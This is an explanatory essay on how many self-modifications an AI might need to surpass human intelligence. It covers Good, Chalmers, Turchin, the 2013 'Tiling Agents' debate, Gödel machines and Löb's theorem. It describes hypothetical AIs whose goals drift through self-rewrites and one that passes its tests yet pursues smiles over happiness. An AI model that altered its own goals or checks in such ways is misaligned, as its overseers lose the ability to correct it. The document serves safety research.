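# How many self-modifications an AI would need to reach superhuman intelligence

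## What a self-modification is and why their number matters

A self-modification is a change that an artificial intelligence (AI) makes to itself and that alters how it will think or act afterwards. Recursive self-improvement is a process made up of such changes, in which each improvement makes the AI, or its successor, better at producing the next one. Many writers on AI expect this process to produce machines that surpass the best human minds, but some think it would take a hundred changes or fewer, and others billions. The number matters for safety because each change may damage the system or the goals that its builders gave it. It also matters for forecasting because changes that must follow one another take time.

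The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. He concluded that it could design a still better machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's machine starts out above the human level, but the process might also begin lower down, with what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called a seed AI. In a mailing-list message headed *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky says he invented the term, and he defines it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) accepts that, in principle, a system well below human intelligence could set off the same process if it could design something better than itself. He adds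 that it is not obvious that any such system exists, and that humans are still the clearest example of designers with this capacity.

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) calls self-improvement recursive only if the system gets better at improving itself. He points out that some computer viruses rewrite their own code merely to escape detection, which improves nothing. A genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate solutions to a problem, does improve its results, but it is unlikely to replace its overall method with a fundamentally more capable one. Engineering a faster type of memory would qualify as recursive self-improvement, but buying more memory would not, because the enlarged system is no better at improving itself.

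### What counts as one step

Writers have used "step" to mean at least four different events, so a count of steps means little unless the step is defined.

The smallest kind of self-modification is a weight update. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training repeatedly makes small changes to them in response to data. A reasoning program makes a similar change when it revises a belief. In a 2013 online discussion, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one participant argued that merely learning about its surroundings already makes an agent a self-modifier, and another said that the learning algorithms then in use were already self-modifiers.

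A code rewrite goes further, because the system edits the instructions it runs. A system that relies on a language model (a neural network that produces text) may instead edit its prompt, the written instructions that steer the model without changing its weights. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, working on its own code. The first pass might gain 20% and the second 3%, and after a few more the gains would fall to zero. With these illustrative figures, the chain of self-modifications ends after a handful of steps, with a total gain of about 24%.

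A change of learning algorithm alters the fixed procedure a system uses to turn data into new weights or beliefs. Such changes are rarer, and a single one can affect every later weight update.

The largest unit is a new model generation, a whole system that replaces the old one. Chalmers builds his version of Good's argument on this unit. In his notation, AI₁ is the first machine more intelligent than any human, and δ is the margin by which its intelligence exceeds its creator's. Each machine AIₙ then creates AIₙ₊₁, which counts as a new generation only if it exceeds AIₙ's intelligence by at least δ. Chalmers notes that the argument could cover a limited number of generations, such as 100, provided that this many increases add up to superintelligence. People may also do part of the work in each generation, which Yampolskiy calls indirect recursive improvement. He reserves "direct" for a system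 that is responsible for all of its own modifications.

These units nest inside one another, so one system can have very different totals depending on which unit is counted. A spam filter that adjusts its weights after every message and handles a hundred messages a second makes more than three billion weight updates in a year. If its programmers leave it alone, it makes no code rewrites, changes of learning algorithm or new generations in that time. It could accurately be described as having modified itself billions of times or not at all. Even the count of weight updates depends on a convention, because one update to a network with a billion weights may change all of them at once, which could count as one modification or a billion.

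Participants in the thread *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* looked for a principled way to distinguish self-modification from other changes. One of them used the Turing machine, an idealised computer from mathematical logic with a changing memory and a fixed table of rules for what to do next. On this view, only a change to the rules counts as self-modification, so a calculator does not modify itself when someone presses a key, because only its memory changes. Someone replied that a universal Turing machine can read another machine's rules from its memory and carry them out, and that those rules may change while the universal machine's own table stays fixed. Whether a change is to the rules or to the data therefore depends partly on the level at which one describes the system.

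The distinction still matters in practice. Another participant imagined an AI with unchangeable procedures for thinking and deciding and a changeable store of beliefs. If it came to believe that it should overwrite everything it knew with the digits of pi, it could not do so. The participant conceded that the same restrictions might keep the AI from becoming very intelligent. They would also protect its goals only partly, because a goal written into fixed code refers to things in the world, and the AI's changeable beliefs determine what those things are. Weight updates and changes of belief can therefore be risky too, although a fixed procedure limits what they can do.

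### Needed, chosen and sequential steps

People who disagree about the number of self-modifications often confuse three questions: how many an AI would need to pass human intelligence, how many it would choose to make, and how many it would have to make one after another.

The number needed depends on the starting point, the target and the size of each gain, and the changes need not be recursive. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, divides the ways an AI could improve into hardware, learning, code and goals, with around 30 sublevels in all. He expects diminishing returns on each, but he also expects gains on different sublevels to multiply, so a system that doubled its performance in one way and tripled it in another would end up six times better. If 30 gains of 26% multiplied, they would improve performance about a thousandfold. Turchin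 concludes that an AI could reach a mild form of superintelligence without any recursion. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the gains multiply, and improving one part of a program often does little when another part limits overall performance.

An AI might choose to make far more changes than it needed. Good's argument doesn't imply that a machine would stop once it had overtaken people, and any later changes don't count toward the number it needed to get there. Turchin describes an extreme case, the optimization trap, in which the expected gains from further self-improvement are always so large that the system never returns to the problem it set out to solve. However, he also says that an AI racing a rival that spends no time on improving itself may settle for a few quick, predictable changes.

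Steps are sequential when each depends on the result of the one before. Turchin's 30 gains could be 30 sequential steps, or only one if different copies of the AI worked on the different parts at the same time. Similarly, a system that tests a thousand modifications in parallel, keeps the best and discards the rest has taken only one step.

The sequential count bears most directly on how long the process takes, but a long chain can still be quick. Chalmers considers a machine that takes two years to produce a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The successor produces the next generation in one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many generations would take four years in total. Chalmers says physical limits rule out the infinity, but the example shows that a number of steps can't be turned into a date without knowing how long each one takes. For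 safety, the relevant count includes every change the system adopts, since any of them may do harm, whether or not other changes depended on it.

### The risk over a long chain

Suppose that each adopted change has a probability *p* of ruining the system or its goals, and that the failures are independent, so that surviving one change reveals nothing about the next. The chance of surviving a single change is 1 − *p*, and the chance of surviving *n* of them is

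(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When *np* is small, the chance of surviving all *n* steps is close to 1 − *np*. A 99% chance of survival therefore requires *np* to be about 0.01. For ten steps, *p* can be as high as 0.001, or one failure in a thousand. For a billion steps, the order of magnitude that Yudkowsky had in mind, *p* has to be about 10⁻¹¹, or one failure in a hundred billion. If the chance of failure at each step were one in a million, a system would survive ten steps 99.999% of the time, but its chance of surviving a billion would be about one in 10⁴³⁴.

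Testing could plausibly establish the looser of these standards. By a common statistical rule, about 3/*p* trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*. That means 3,000 trials for the chain of ten steps and 300 billion for the chain of a billion, and the trials would have to resemble the situations the system later faces. The post that opened *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* therefore rejects statistical testing for any modification that could cause a catastrophe and proposes something closer to mathematical proof.

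All of this assumes that the steps fail independently, but they may share a single cause of failure. If one verification procedure approves every change, has a 1% chance of being unsound and otherwise makes no mistakes, the system has a 99% chance of surviving whether it makes ten changes or a billion. This is why the same post asks for a design with no significant independent chance of failure at each self-modification, rather than just a very small chance.

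The chance of failure may also fall as the system becomes more competent. A participant in the discussion pointed out that failure probabilities of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on add up to less than 2% (about 1.1%) however long the series continues. Someone else asked why the probabilities would fall so fast, and thought it implausible that enough outside help would arrive in time. A more capable system might well check its own changes better, but those changes would also be more complicated. Turchin expects the testing burden to grow exponentially with complexity, and if he is right, the chance of failure could just as easily rise.

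### The gain from each step

Small gains compound, so a system that becomes 1% faster at each step is about a thousand times faster after 694 steps. If each step doubles its speed, ten steps make it 1,024 times faster. The table shows the number of steps needed for a thousandfold gain and the highest failure chance per step that still gives the whole chain a 99% chance of survival, assuming failures are independent.

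| Gain per step | Steps for a thousandfold gain | Tolerable failure chance per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (a doubling) | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | about 73 | 1 in 7,300 |
| 1% | about 694 | 1 in 69,000 |
| 0.1% | about 6,900 | 1 in 690,000 |
| 0.0000007% | 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

In the bottom row, a billion equal steps that together produced only a thousandfold gain would each improve the system by seven parts in a billion. If each step instead improved it by 1%, the billion steps would multiply its speed by a number more than four million digits long, which no physical computer could approach. A chain of a billion changes must therefore consist almost entirely of steps that improve the system by almost nothing, or of steps that do not compound, such as changes of belief.

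Small gains are also hard to detect. Turchin reports a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1% improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games between the old and new versions, which a home computer can play in about a day. At that rate, testing 694 such steps would take nearly two years. The estimate may well be too low. If no game ended in a draw, 5,050 wins and 4,950 losses would be only one standard deviation from an even result, and reaching two standard deviations would take 40,000 games. The number of games needed grows with the inverse square of the gain, so confirming a 0.1% improvement would take a hundred times as many.

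Gains may also shrink from one generation to the next. Chalmers allows that a 10% increase in intelligence might yield only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these gains would never total more than about 21%, however many generations followed. His argument assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If this assumption is false, more generations may not bring an AI to superhuman intelligence.

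All of these factors describe speed or efficiency, which have units. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point about the consequential capabilities of AI systems in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Turchin compares two hypothetical AIs, one that solves ten out of ten tasks of a given difficulty and one that solves nine out of ten harder tasks but fails badly at the last. An average could rate them equal, though only the first is reliable enough to drive a car. Chalmers does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence, and he says his argument could succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He suggests tracking a specific ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, instead of using a general scale. Whether gains in programming would also bring gains in science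 or judgement is a separate question, and the answer may depend on the kind of system.

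## The 2013 dispute over "billions of sequential self-modifications"

Yudkowsky's figure of a billion self-modifications comes from his work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied how an AI could keep its goals while rewriting itself. In June 2013 he shared a draft paper on the subject in a post titled *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* on LessWrong, an online forum. The post's standard was that no change should carry a significant independent chance of failure. In the comments, he said this standard should hold for a billion changes in a row.

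In that form, the figure of a billion is a design requirement and need not be a prediction, just as an engineer may design a bridge to carry far more traffic than anyone expects. But Yudkowsky also used the number to answer an objection, and that answer works only if an AI would make that many changes.

The objection came from Jonah Sinick, a participant who doubted that the paper had much bearing on AI safety. He argued that people constantly make small changes to themselves, and that although their goals shift, determined people can generally keep them close to where they started. He asked why an AI should be different. Yudkowsky replied that humans don't make billions of sequential self-modifications, so their example doesn't show that human-quality reasoning is good enough for that many. Sinick then asked why an AI would need to make billions when humans don't.

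Yudkowsky did not answer this directly. His next reply addressed another part of Sinick's comment, about whether the paper's simplified model resembled any AI that people might build, and explained that the model was only a way to start on a hard problem. Earlier in the exchange, however, he had given some reasons for allowing a long chain of self-modifications. Some might be large and others small, and many gains might come from small ones. He wanted the AI to be as free as possible to change itself while still knowing that it was sane and stable, and a checking procedure that made small changes take a lot of resources would limit that freedom.

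These are good reasons to permit a billion changes, but they don't show that an AI would need that many to reach human intelligence. Sinick replied that an AI didn't have to be as free as possible. He suggested building a limited AI that could work out how to keep goals stable, or a subhuman one that could help people do so. If either plan worked, someone would have solved the problem that made the long chain of self-modifications dangerous before the chain began.

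Yudkowsky came closer to an answer that October, at a meeting between MIRI and some of its critics. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he expected humans and AIs to build advanced AI together, and said programmers would find it harder without an AI's help. He thought an AI without goals might be possible, but guessed that it would take 50 years longer to develop than a safe AI with goals because it couldn't help design itself. On this view, self-modification saves development time, which could be a reason to expect some of it, though a hundred changes might save as much time as a billion.

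### Whether learning already counts

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, thought that MIRI separated self-modification too sharply from everything else an AI does. He called existing learning algorithms self-modifiers. If weight updates count as self-modifications, a spam filter can make more than a billion of them and still work.

Yudkowsky used "self-modification" more narrowly, to mean an agent's deliberate editing of its own low-level algorithms. Changing one's diet to think better, for example, didn't count. He offered "fzoom" as a substitute for anyone who disliked this use of the word. At the October meeting he applied a similar distinction to machine learning. He was basically happy to put a learning component into a safe AI if a well-understood algorithm adjusted its parameters and the component didn't make decisions, especially about self-modification. He viewed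 code changes differently because each one was a potential critical failure.

Steinhardt's point therefore does not refute Yudkowsky's concern about deliberate rewrites. But the narrower definition makes a billion sequential modifications harder to reach. A billion one-line edits would rewrite every line of a ten-million-line program a hundred times. An AI organised like a brain might have more parts to edit, and Yudkowsky did mention editing "neural circuit #12,730,889,136", though he presumably made up the number for effect. Even so, edits to separate circuits need not be sequential.

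The narrower definition also affects what the human example can show. Benja Fallenstein, a Bristol University researcher who had attended MIRI's workshops, discusses the example with Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI in the institute's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). She argues that the changes people can now make to themselves are tiny compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, and that a self-improving AI would probably make much more fundamental ones. Muehlhauser had once moved from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism, which greatly changed how he weighed evidence, but as far as anyone knows his brain kept using the same learning algorithms. Fallenstein adds that even people who change their values stay within a narrow range. An environmentalist may come to reject environmentalism, but nobody comes to believe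 that all everyday tools must be triangular.

Steinhardt conceded part of this in October. He at first disagreed when Yudkowsky said humans were not very self-modifying. Yudkowsky then proposed a scale from 0 for a bacterium to 10 for a superintelligent machine, and put humans at about 2. Steinhardt said he would accept that rating for self-modification, but he had been thinking of robustness, in the sense that no single part of the brain makes a decision alone and the brain keeps working after losing a part.

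So human learning is weak evidence that an AI could safely make deep changes to itself, but much better evidence for Sinick's point that a mind can reach the human level without making such changes.

### Failure chances that fall along the chain

Sinick also questioned whether a long chain had to be so dangerous, and proposed the series of failure chances 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on. More generally, if failures are independent and no single change is certain to fail, an AI has some chance of surviving an endless chain exactly when the failure chances add up to a finite number.

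For a chain of only a billion changes, the chance of failure need not fall so steeply. Suppose the first change has a 0.01 chance of failure, the second has half that chance, the third has a third of it, and so on, so that the thousandth is a thousandth as likely to fail as the first. Over a billion changes, these chances add up to about 0.21, which gives the AI an 81% chance of survival. If the first change had a failure chance of one in 2,100, the AI's chance of survival would be about 99%.

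However, a falling series only postpones the need for extreme reliability. In Sinick's example, the tenth change already has a one in 100 billion chance of failing, and every later change has to be safer still. Over a billion independent changes, the average risk has to be at least that low, whether or not the risk is spread evenly. The advantage of a falling series is that it puts most of the danger at the start, when the AI is weakest and its builders have the best chance of repairing it.

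The participant who doubted that enough outside help would arrive in time also asked how the chance of failure could fall if the failures were statistically independent. Independent failures can become less likely over time. Ten rolls of dice, for example, are independent even if each die has more sides than the one before, which makes rolling a one less likely each time. But something still has to make the later changes safer.

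Sinick answered by comparing an AI to the Chinese economy, which he described as a self-improving system with the "goal" of raising its output. The economy had stagnated for a long time but had come much closer to growing continually, and he expected its growth to become even more stable. By default, he expected an AI's goals to become more stable too. One weakness of the analogy is that an economy can shrink for a year and recover, but the failures that worried Yudkowsky would leave an AI unwilling to restore its old goals and people unable to make it do so.

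In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect errors in an AI's goals to be especially persistent. If an AI came to believe that things fall upward, its predictions would fail, and the undamaged parts of the system could detect the error. If a modification changed a tenth of its goals, no observation would reveal the error to the unchanged parts. Greater intelligence might therefore reduce errors in beliefs without reducing errors in goals.

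Steinhardt wasn't convinced that errors in an AI's values were so different from errors in its other beliefs, because an AI might follow a fixed rule for inferring what to value from evidence. Yudkowsky expected that getting such a rule right would be about 10% of the work, and that the other 90% would be making sure it kept working throughout self-improvement. Steinhardt's proposal gives a falling series a plausible cause, because a more capable AI would make better inferences about what to value. But it works only while the rule stays intact, and a self-modification could change the rule.

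### Steinhardt's martingale

Steinhardt accepted that small risks could accumulate over a long chain, but he would first try to address them with a martingale rather than mathematical proof. A martingale is a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals the present value, like the fortune of a gambler who makes only fair bets. He wanted to balance any step towards failure with the chance of a step away from it, so that the total risk could stay bounded over a very long chain even if every step was partly random.

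Wei Dai, another participant, asked which random quantity he had in mind. Fallenstein suggested one by imagining a civilisation that wants to survive forever. Let *X*(*t*) be the share of the universe's resources that it controls at time *t*, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). If the share ever falls to 0, it stays there. Now suppose that the civilisation finds a strategy under which its expected share never falls, so that for every later time *t*′, given the information available at *t*,

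E[*X*(*t*′)] ≥ *X*(*t*).

Since *X* can never exceed 1, its expected value can't be greater than the probability that it is above 0. Therefore

P[*X*(*t*′) > 0] ≥ E[*X*(*t*′)] ≥ *X*(*t*).

A civilisation that starts with 99% of the resources thus has at least a 99% chance of never losing everything, however long it waits. For an AI, *X* would be some measure of quality that reaches 0 only in a catastrophe. (Steinhardt noted that a quantity whose expected value never falls is properly a submartingale. He had used the word supermartingale, which fits if the quantity measures failure instead of success.)

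This bound can hold even when many changes make the AI worse. Suppose *X* starts at 0.99, and each change is equally likely to improve the AI, raising *X* by 0.01, or make it worse, lowering *X* by 0.01. If *X* stops changing once it reaches 0 or 1, it has a 99% chance of ending at 1.

The bound allows far fewer changes if a single change can be fatal. Suppose each change has a one-in-a-million chance of sending *X* to 0. To keep its expected value from falling, *X* has to rise a little after every success. Since *X* can't go above 1, an AI that starts at 0.99 reaches that limit after about 10,000 changes, far short of a billion.

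Fallenstein herself doubted that the martingale solved anything, because she thought it mostly restated the requirement that risks should not accumulate, without explaining how to build an AI that met it. In her interview with MIRI, she granted that it was more flexible than a fixed limit on every step, because it sometimes allowed slightly larger risks. For example, an AI at 0.99 could accept a 0.5% risk of ruin if success would raise it to 0.995. But she still thought most rewrites would require extremely high confidence.

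Steinhardt agreed that he might only have rephrased the problem, but thought the new wording suggested ways to solve it. One was to have the AI take a risk only when it expected to learn something that would reduce later risks. Another was to combine the danger to humanity and the AI's knowledge of what people want into a single quantity, and forbid any action expected to make that quantity worse.

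Yudkowsky said he didn't know where to begin with such a proposal, because he couldn't see where the basic statistical guarantees would come from. Testing could provide them only if later cases came from the same distribution as the tests, and each new context would break the guarantee. A reply pointed out that not all statistical tests need independent draws from one distribution. But any test needs some assumption that connects the cases it has covered to later ones.

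This disagreement came up again at the October meeting. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that makes people happy when its only way of doing so is to make them smile. It passes 10,000 tests, becomes powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, and fills the world with them. The tests were accurate, but its programmers had misunderstood its goal. Steinhardt called this AI extraordinarily dysfunctional. He argued that the world changes all the time, and that a system that couldn't cope with change would not reach even subhuman intelligence. His argument is persuasive about an AI's understanding of the world, which has to be good for the AI to work at all. But Yudkowsky's AI has that understanding. It knows the difference between smiles and happiness, and it pursues smiles because they are its goal.

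Yudkowsky doubted that statistical testing could give even 90% confidence in a superintelligent AI, and hoped for a proof instead. An AI that reasons with probabilities might be able to show that it expected each change to improve its reasoning, without each change adding an independent chance of error. This partly resembled Steinhardt's condition, since both men wanted a quantity that self-modification would not be expected to make worse. They disagreed mainly about what could guarantee it.

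### Whether an AI would have to be perfect already

Other participants tried to answer Sinick's question about why an AI would need billions of self-modifications. One said that an AI could change itself more easily than people can, since people have no direct access to their own source code. Another objected that this explained why an AI could make billions of changes, not why it would need to. This participant added that humans prove that human-level intelligence doesn't require billions of self-modifications, but that whether a higher level requires them was still an open question.

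Another comment did argue that self-modification would be necessary, because software is always imperfect. The commenter reasoned that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly every kind of intellectual work, would need to modify itself unless it was already perfect or so close that the difference couldn't matter. People have practically never written perfect software, so the first AGI would need improvement. Humans might improve it at first, but it would make no sense for them to continue once the AI was sufficiently smarter than they were. The AI would then have to modify itself a lot, unless human intelligence was already close to the ideal or people happened to build something close to it on their first attempt.

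The commenter confuses passing human intelligence with reaching the best possible intelligence. A crane can lift more than any person without being the best possible crane, and an AI may likewise outperform every human scientist while having thousands of flaws. It needs further changes only if it has some further aim. By the commenter's account, humans keep improving the AI until it is well beyond them, in which case it needs no self-modifications to pass human intelligence.

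The later part of the argument is also doubtful. The same commenter noted that human intelligence had required billions of sequential modifications, though not self-modifications. But evolution has no intelligence, so a designer need not be cleverer than the thing it improves. People might keep improving an AI that surpassed them by testing variants and keeping the better ones. In the interview, Fallenstein spoke of the "relatively small number of tweaks" that evolution had made to human brains in five million years. She was describing a much shorter period than the commenter was, and the number of steps evolution took depends on where one starts to count.

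If an AI did have to continue improving alone, it would not necessarily need many improvements. A few changes to its learning algorithm might improve it more than a million small edits. Writers on AI safety have since used the abbreviation KANSI ("known-algorithm non-self-improving") for a scenario in which people build a powerful AI that does not modify itself extensively.

### The emulated human and the millionth AI

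Steinhardt and Fallenstein resumed the argument in a later LessWrong discussion. Steinhardt said that people can predict their own and others' behavior at least somewhat reliably, whether or not they prove things about themselves, and asked why an AI should be fundamentally different. Fallenstein replied with a thought experiment about a whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical program that reproduces a particular person's brain in enough detail to think as that person does.

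The emulation is of Steinhardt himself. It tries to become superintelligent while preserving its values, so that it can save the world, by making billions of mostly small changes to itself. It judges which changes are safe by careful but imperfect human reasoning, which eventually becomes better than human. Fallenstein expected it to end up with very different values or stop functioning altogether, unless it gave up before reaching a billion changes because it realised that ordinary reasoning couldn't give it the confidence it needed in each one. The only remedy she knew of was to use formally verified proofs for most of the changes, but she said that a convincing case for the safety of ordinary reasoning here would shift her view.

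Fallenstein may well be right about the risk, but giving up early is a failure only if the emulation needs all those changes. Because it starts with a human mind, a modest number of real improvements might take it past the best humans. If it stopped after a thousand changes, a failure chance of one in 100,000 per change would give it a 99% chance of success. That standard is a million times looser than the one for a billion changes, though unaided human judgement might still not meet it for changes to a brain. The emulation could also keep an unmodified copy of itself to inspect each new version and reject any whose values had shifted. That would catch some failures, although the copy would have more trouble judging versions as they became much cleverer than itself.

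Fallenstein's next argument concerned this last difficulty. In a chain of a million AIs, each of which builds the next, the people who build the first can't check the design of the millionth, because the 999,999th will have designed it using principles they don't understand. The builders need a general reason to trust it, such as that every AI in the chain builds only safe successors. The first AI isn't clever enough to check the millionth design either, so it needs to be able to reason in the same way. This leads to the Löbian obstacle, which is the difficulty that an AI relying on proofs has in trusting a successor that reasons as it does.

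Here each step is a new generation of AI rather than a small rewrite. More importantly, the argument doesn't depend on a long chain of steps. If the third AI is already too complicated for people to understand, they need a general reason to trust it even if there is never a fourth. So Sinick could be right about the billion self-modifications without undermining Fallenstein's case for studying trust between an AI and its successor.

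### Checking one rewrite at a time

Steinhardt replied with an example from program analysis, the study of how to establish what a program will do without running it in every situation. Suppose an AI is a program with a description of the world, a number called "utility" that measures how well things are going, and a procedure for choosing actions. Before replacing that procedure with a new one, the AI must establish that after some finite time the new procedure will always produce higher utility than the old one would have.

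Steinhardt thought it was probably impossible to decide this for every procedure, but the AI can choose a new procedure that is easy to analyse. It might divide all possible states of the world into a finite number of groups, and record that one group can lead to another if any state in the first can lead to any state in the second. The resulting map includes every route the program could take, though it may also include some it couldn't. If the map has no route from the present group to a bad one, the program is safe from that outcome, as long as its description of the world is right. An AI that accepted only changes it could check in this way would reject many harmless ones, but Steinhardt didn't think this would hold it back much, because such methods had been very successful on fairly complex systems.

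Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work started from requiring a proof of safety for each modification. She wasn't worried that some safe changes would have no proof. Program analysis can show, for instance, that a loop will end because a counter decreases on each pass. She found it much harder to see how such analysis could check a program that writes another program, which writes another, until a distant descendant acts in the world based on what it learns there. She thought that would require the AI to reason that its successor would reason correctly.

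Steinhardt mainly complained that MIRI's argument was too abstract. He wanted concrete examples of the difficulty, and those he knew from his own work on AI and verification suggested the opposite. Fallenstein could offer simplified models of AIs that reason by logic, but she couldn't describe a real self-rewriting AGI that faced the obstacle, because nobody could yet describe a real AGI of any kind. She suggested that Steinhardt expected some safe form of reasoning to exist that was closer to human thought than to formal logic, and he essentially agreed. She thought this possible but not very likely, and asked how anyone would find it.

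Steinhardt's method suits changes whose effects stay within a small part of the program. Another participant described a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box containing a button that kills a puppy. A safety module blocks any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The AI can then rewrite its whole program, including the safety module, but the module must still approve every plan. The participant asked whether the module would block the replacement of a slow sorting method with a faster one. It presumably would not need to, because both methods put a list in the same order. A billion changes of that sort might never endanger the puppy, but the same reasoning does not cover changes to the safety module itself.

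Fallenstein made a similar distinction in the interview with MIRI. She said an AI might rely partly on experience when changing how it processes images, since it could recover from a mistake there. She did not expect it to do so when changing the code that checks whether future rewrites will preserve its goals. If only one change in a million could affect the AI's goals or that checking code, and the AI could recover from errors in all the others, a chain of a billion changes would contain a thousand dangerous ones. A failure chance of one in 100,000 for each of those would give the AI a 99% chance of surviving the chain.

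## Machines that must prove each rewrite safe

If an AI had to prove that each rewrite was an improvement before making it, the billionth rewrite could be as safe as the first, because a mathematical proof is as reliable as its axioms, however many proofs came before it. Researchers have described in theory how such an AI might operate, and their designs show how much such proofs can guarantee over a long chain of rewrites.

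### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a hypothetical computer that can rewrite any part of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired the design.

The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, a proof searcher, looks for proofs about the machine itself. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the machine should prefer. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime, minus a penalty for the computing it uses.

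The proof searcher tries out short programs that generate proofs. These programs may also write a candidate replacement for the machine's software. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a valid rule of inference, so an invalid proof can't arise. The machine then checks whether the last line of the proof has a particular form, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. Simplified, it is

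*u*(switch to the new software at time *t*) > *u*(keep the present software at time *t*),

where *u* is the expected utility. If time *t* has not yet passed, the machine waits for it and switches. The new software may overwrite everything except a few parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. It may even change the utility function, but only if the old utility function ranks the change as an improvement.

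The right-hand side of the inequality covers everything the present software might do later, including any better rewrite it might find. From this, Schmidhuber derives his global optimality theorem. If the axioms are consistent, the machine switches only when switching now has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. "Optimal" here means only better than waiting, so a machine with a slow proof searcher and a short life might correctly accept a mediocre rewrite because it would find nothing better in time.

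A single proof can also cover a whole chain of rewrites. Schmidhuber argues that the utility of the first rewrite already includes the effects of all the rewrites that follow from it, so the machine will make it only if those effects are good on balance. This applies even to a first rewrite that removes the proof requirement for later ones. His machine therefore avoids a separate chance of failure at each step, as long as the axioms are true and the hardware works. He concedes that physical hardware makes errors, so a real machine could rely only on statements that are true with some probability. If those errors were independent, some risk would again build up along the chain, although error correction could make it very small.

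### How many rewrites a Gödel machine would make

The optimality theorem applies only to rewrites that the machine actually makes, so it does not give their number, which might be zero. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which no target theorem is provable, in which case the machine would run its original software forever.

The machine might also rewrite itself only once. If the best available policy is to press a lever as quickly as possible for the rest of its life, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It would then be less intelligent than before, but the rewrite would still be optimal under the theorem. A single rewrite can replace nearly all the software, so one step could also contain an improvement that another machine would spread over a thousand.

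Schmidhuber expects that limited rewrites will often be easier to justify than total ones, which suggests a longer series of rewrites. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one subroutine is worth the time it takes to install the change. He also considers a version of the machine that accepts any rewrite it can prove will not make things worse. If the utility function did not penalize time spent switching, this version could alternate between two equally good programs a billion times and gain nothing.

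The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will find the useful rewrites that exist. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and "this rewrite is useful" may be one of them. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) claim a related result in a preprint, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, for a class of self-modifying programs that they consider equivalent to the Gödel machine. They argue that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement. Such results don't rule out proofs for particular rewrites, and Schmidhuber points out that when a rewrite can't be proved useful, people can't prove it either.

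Search time is a more practical limit. Schmidhuber's initial proof searcher gives each proof-generating program a share of its time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. Suppose the programming language has 64 instructions and the shortest program that produces a useful proof is 20 instructions long. That program gets about one part in 10³⁶ of the time. A computer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about 40 billion years to run each of that program's operations. The machine can rewrite its proof searcher to speed it up, but it has to find the first such rewrite with the original, slow searcher. Schmidhuber says that hidden constants in earlier methods, which can't modify their own search procedure, are typically far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰. His machine avoids them only if some large speed-up happens to have a short proof.

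Zhang and colleagues find that builders of practical self-improving systems have given up on proof and rely on statistical estimates or tests. One of these systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but uses tests instead of proofs.

### Löb's theorem

To evaluate a rewrite, a Gödel machine has to work out how well the new software will do. If the new software also makes its decisions by proof, the machine needs some reason to trust those proofs. In the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky complained that Schmidhuber's rule for swapping programs was underspecified for agents with limited computing power. The draft paper he shared there, written with Marcello Herreshoff, studies the problem of trusting a successor in a simpler setting. The title refers to agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve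 similar agents in turn, like repeating tiles on a floor.

The obstacle they found comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let *T* be a consistent system of axioms and rules that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let φ be any statement in its language. One would like *T* to contain a proof that its own proofs are reliable, in the sense that

if φ is provable in *T*, then φ is true.

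Löb showed that *T* can prove "if φ is provable in *T*, then φ" only when *T* can prove φ. If φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, this gives Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence, *S*, which means "if *S* is provable in *T*, then φ". Suppose the conditional above is provable, and suppose *S* is provable too. Checking a proof is mechanical, so *T* also contains a proof that *S* is provable. Together with *S*, this yields a proof of φ, and by the conditional φ is then true. So if *S* is provable, φ is true, which is what *S* means. This argument is therefore a proof of *S*, and since *S* has a proof, φ follows.

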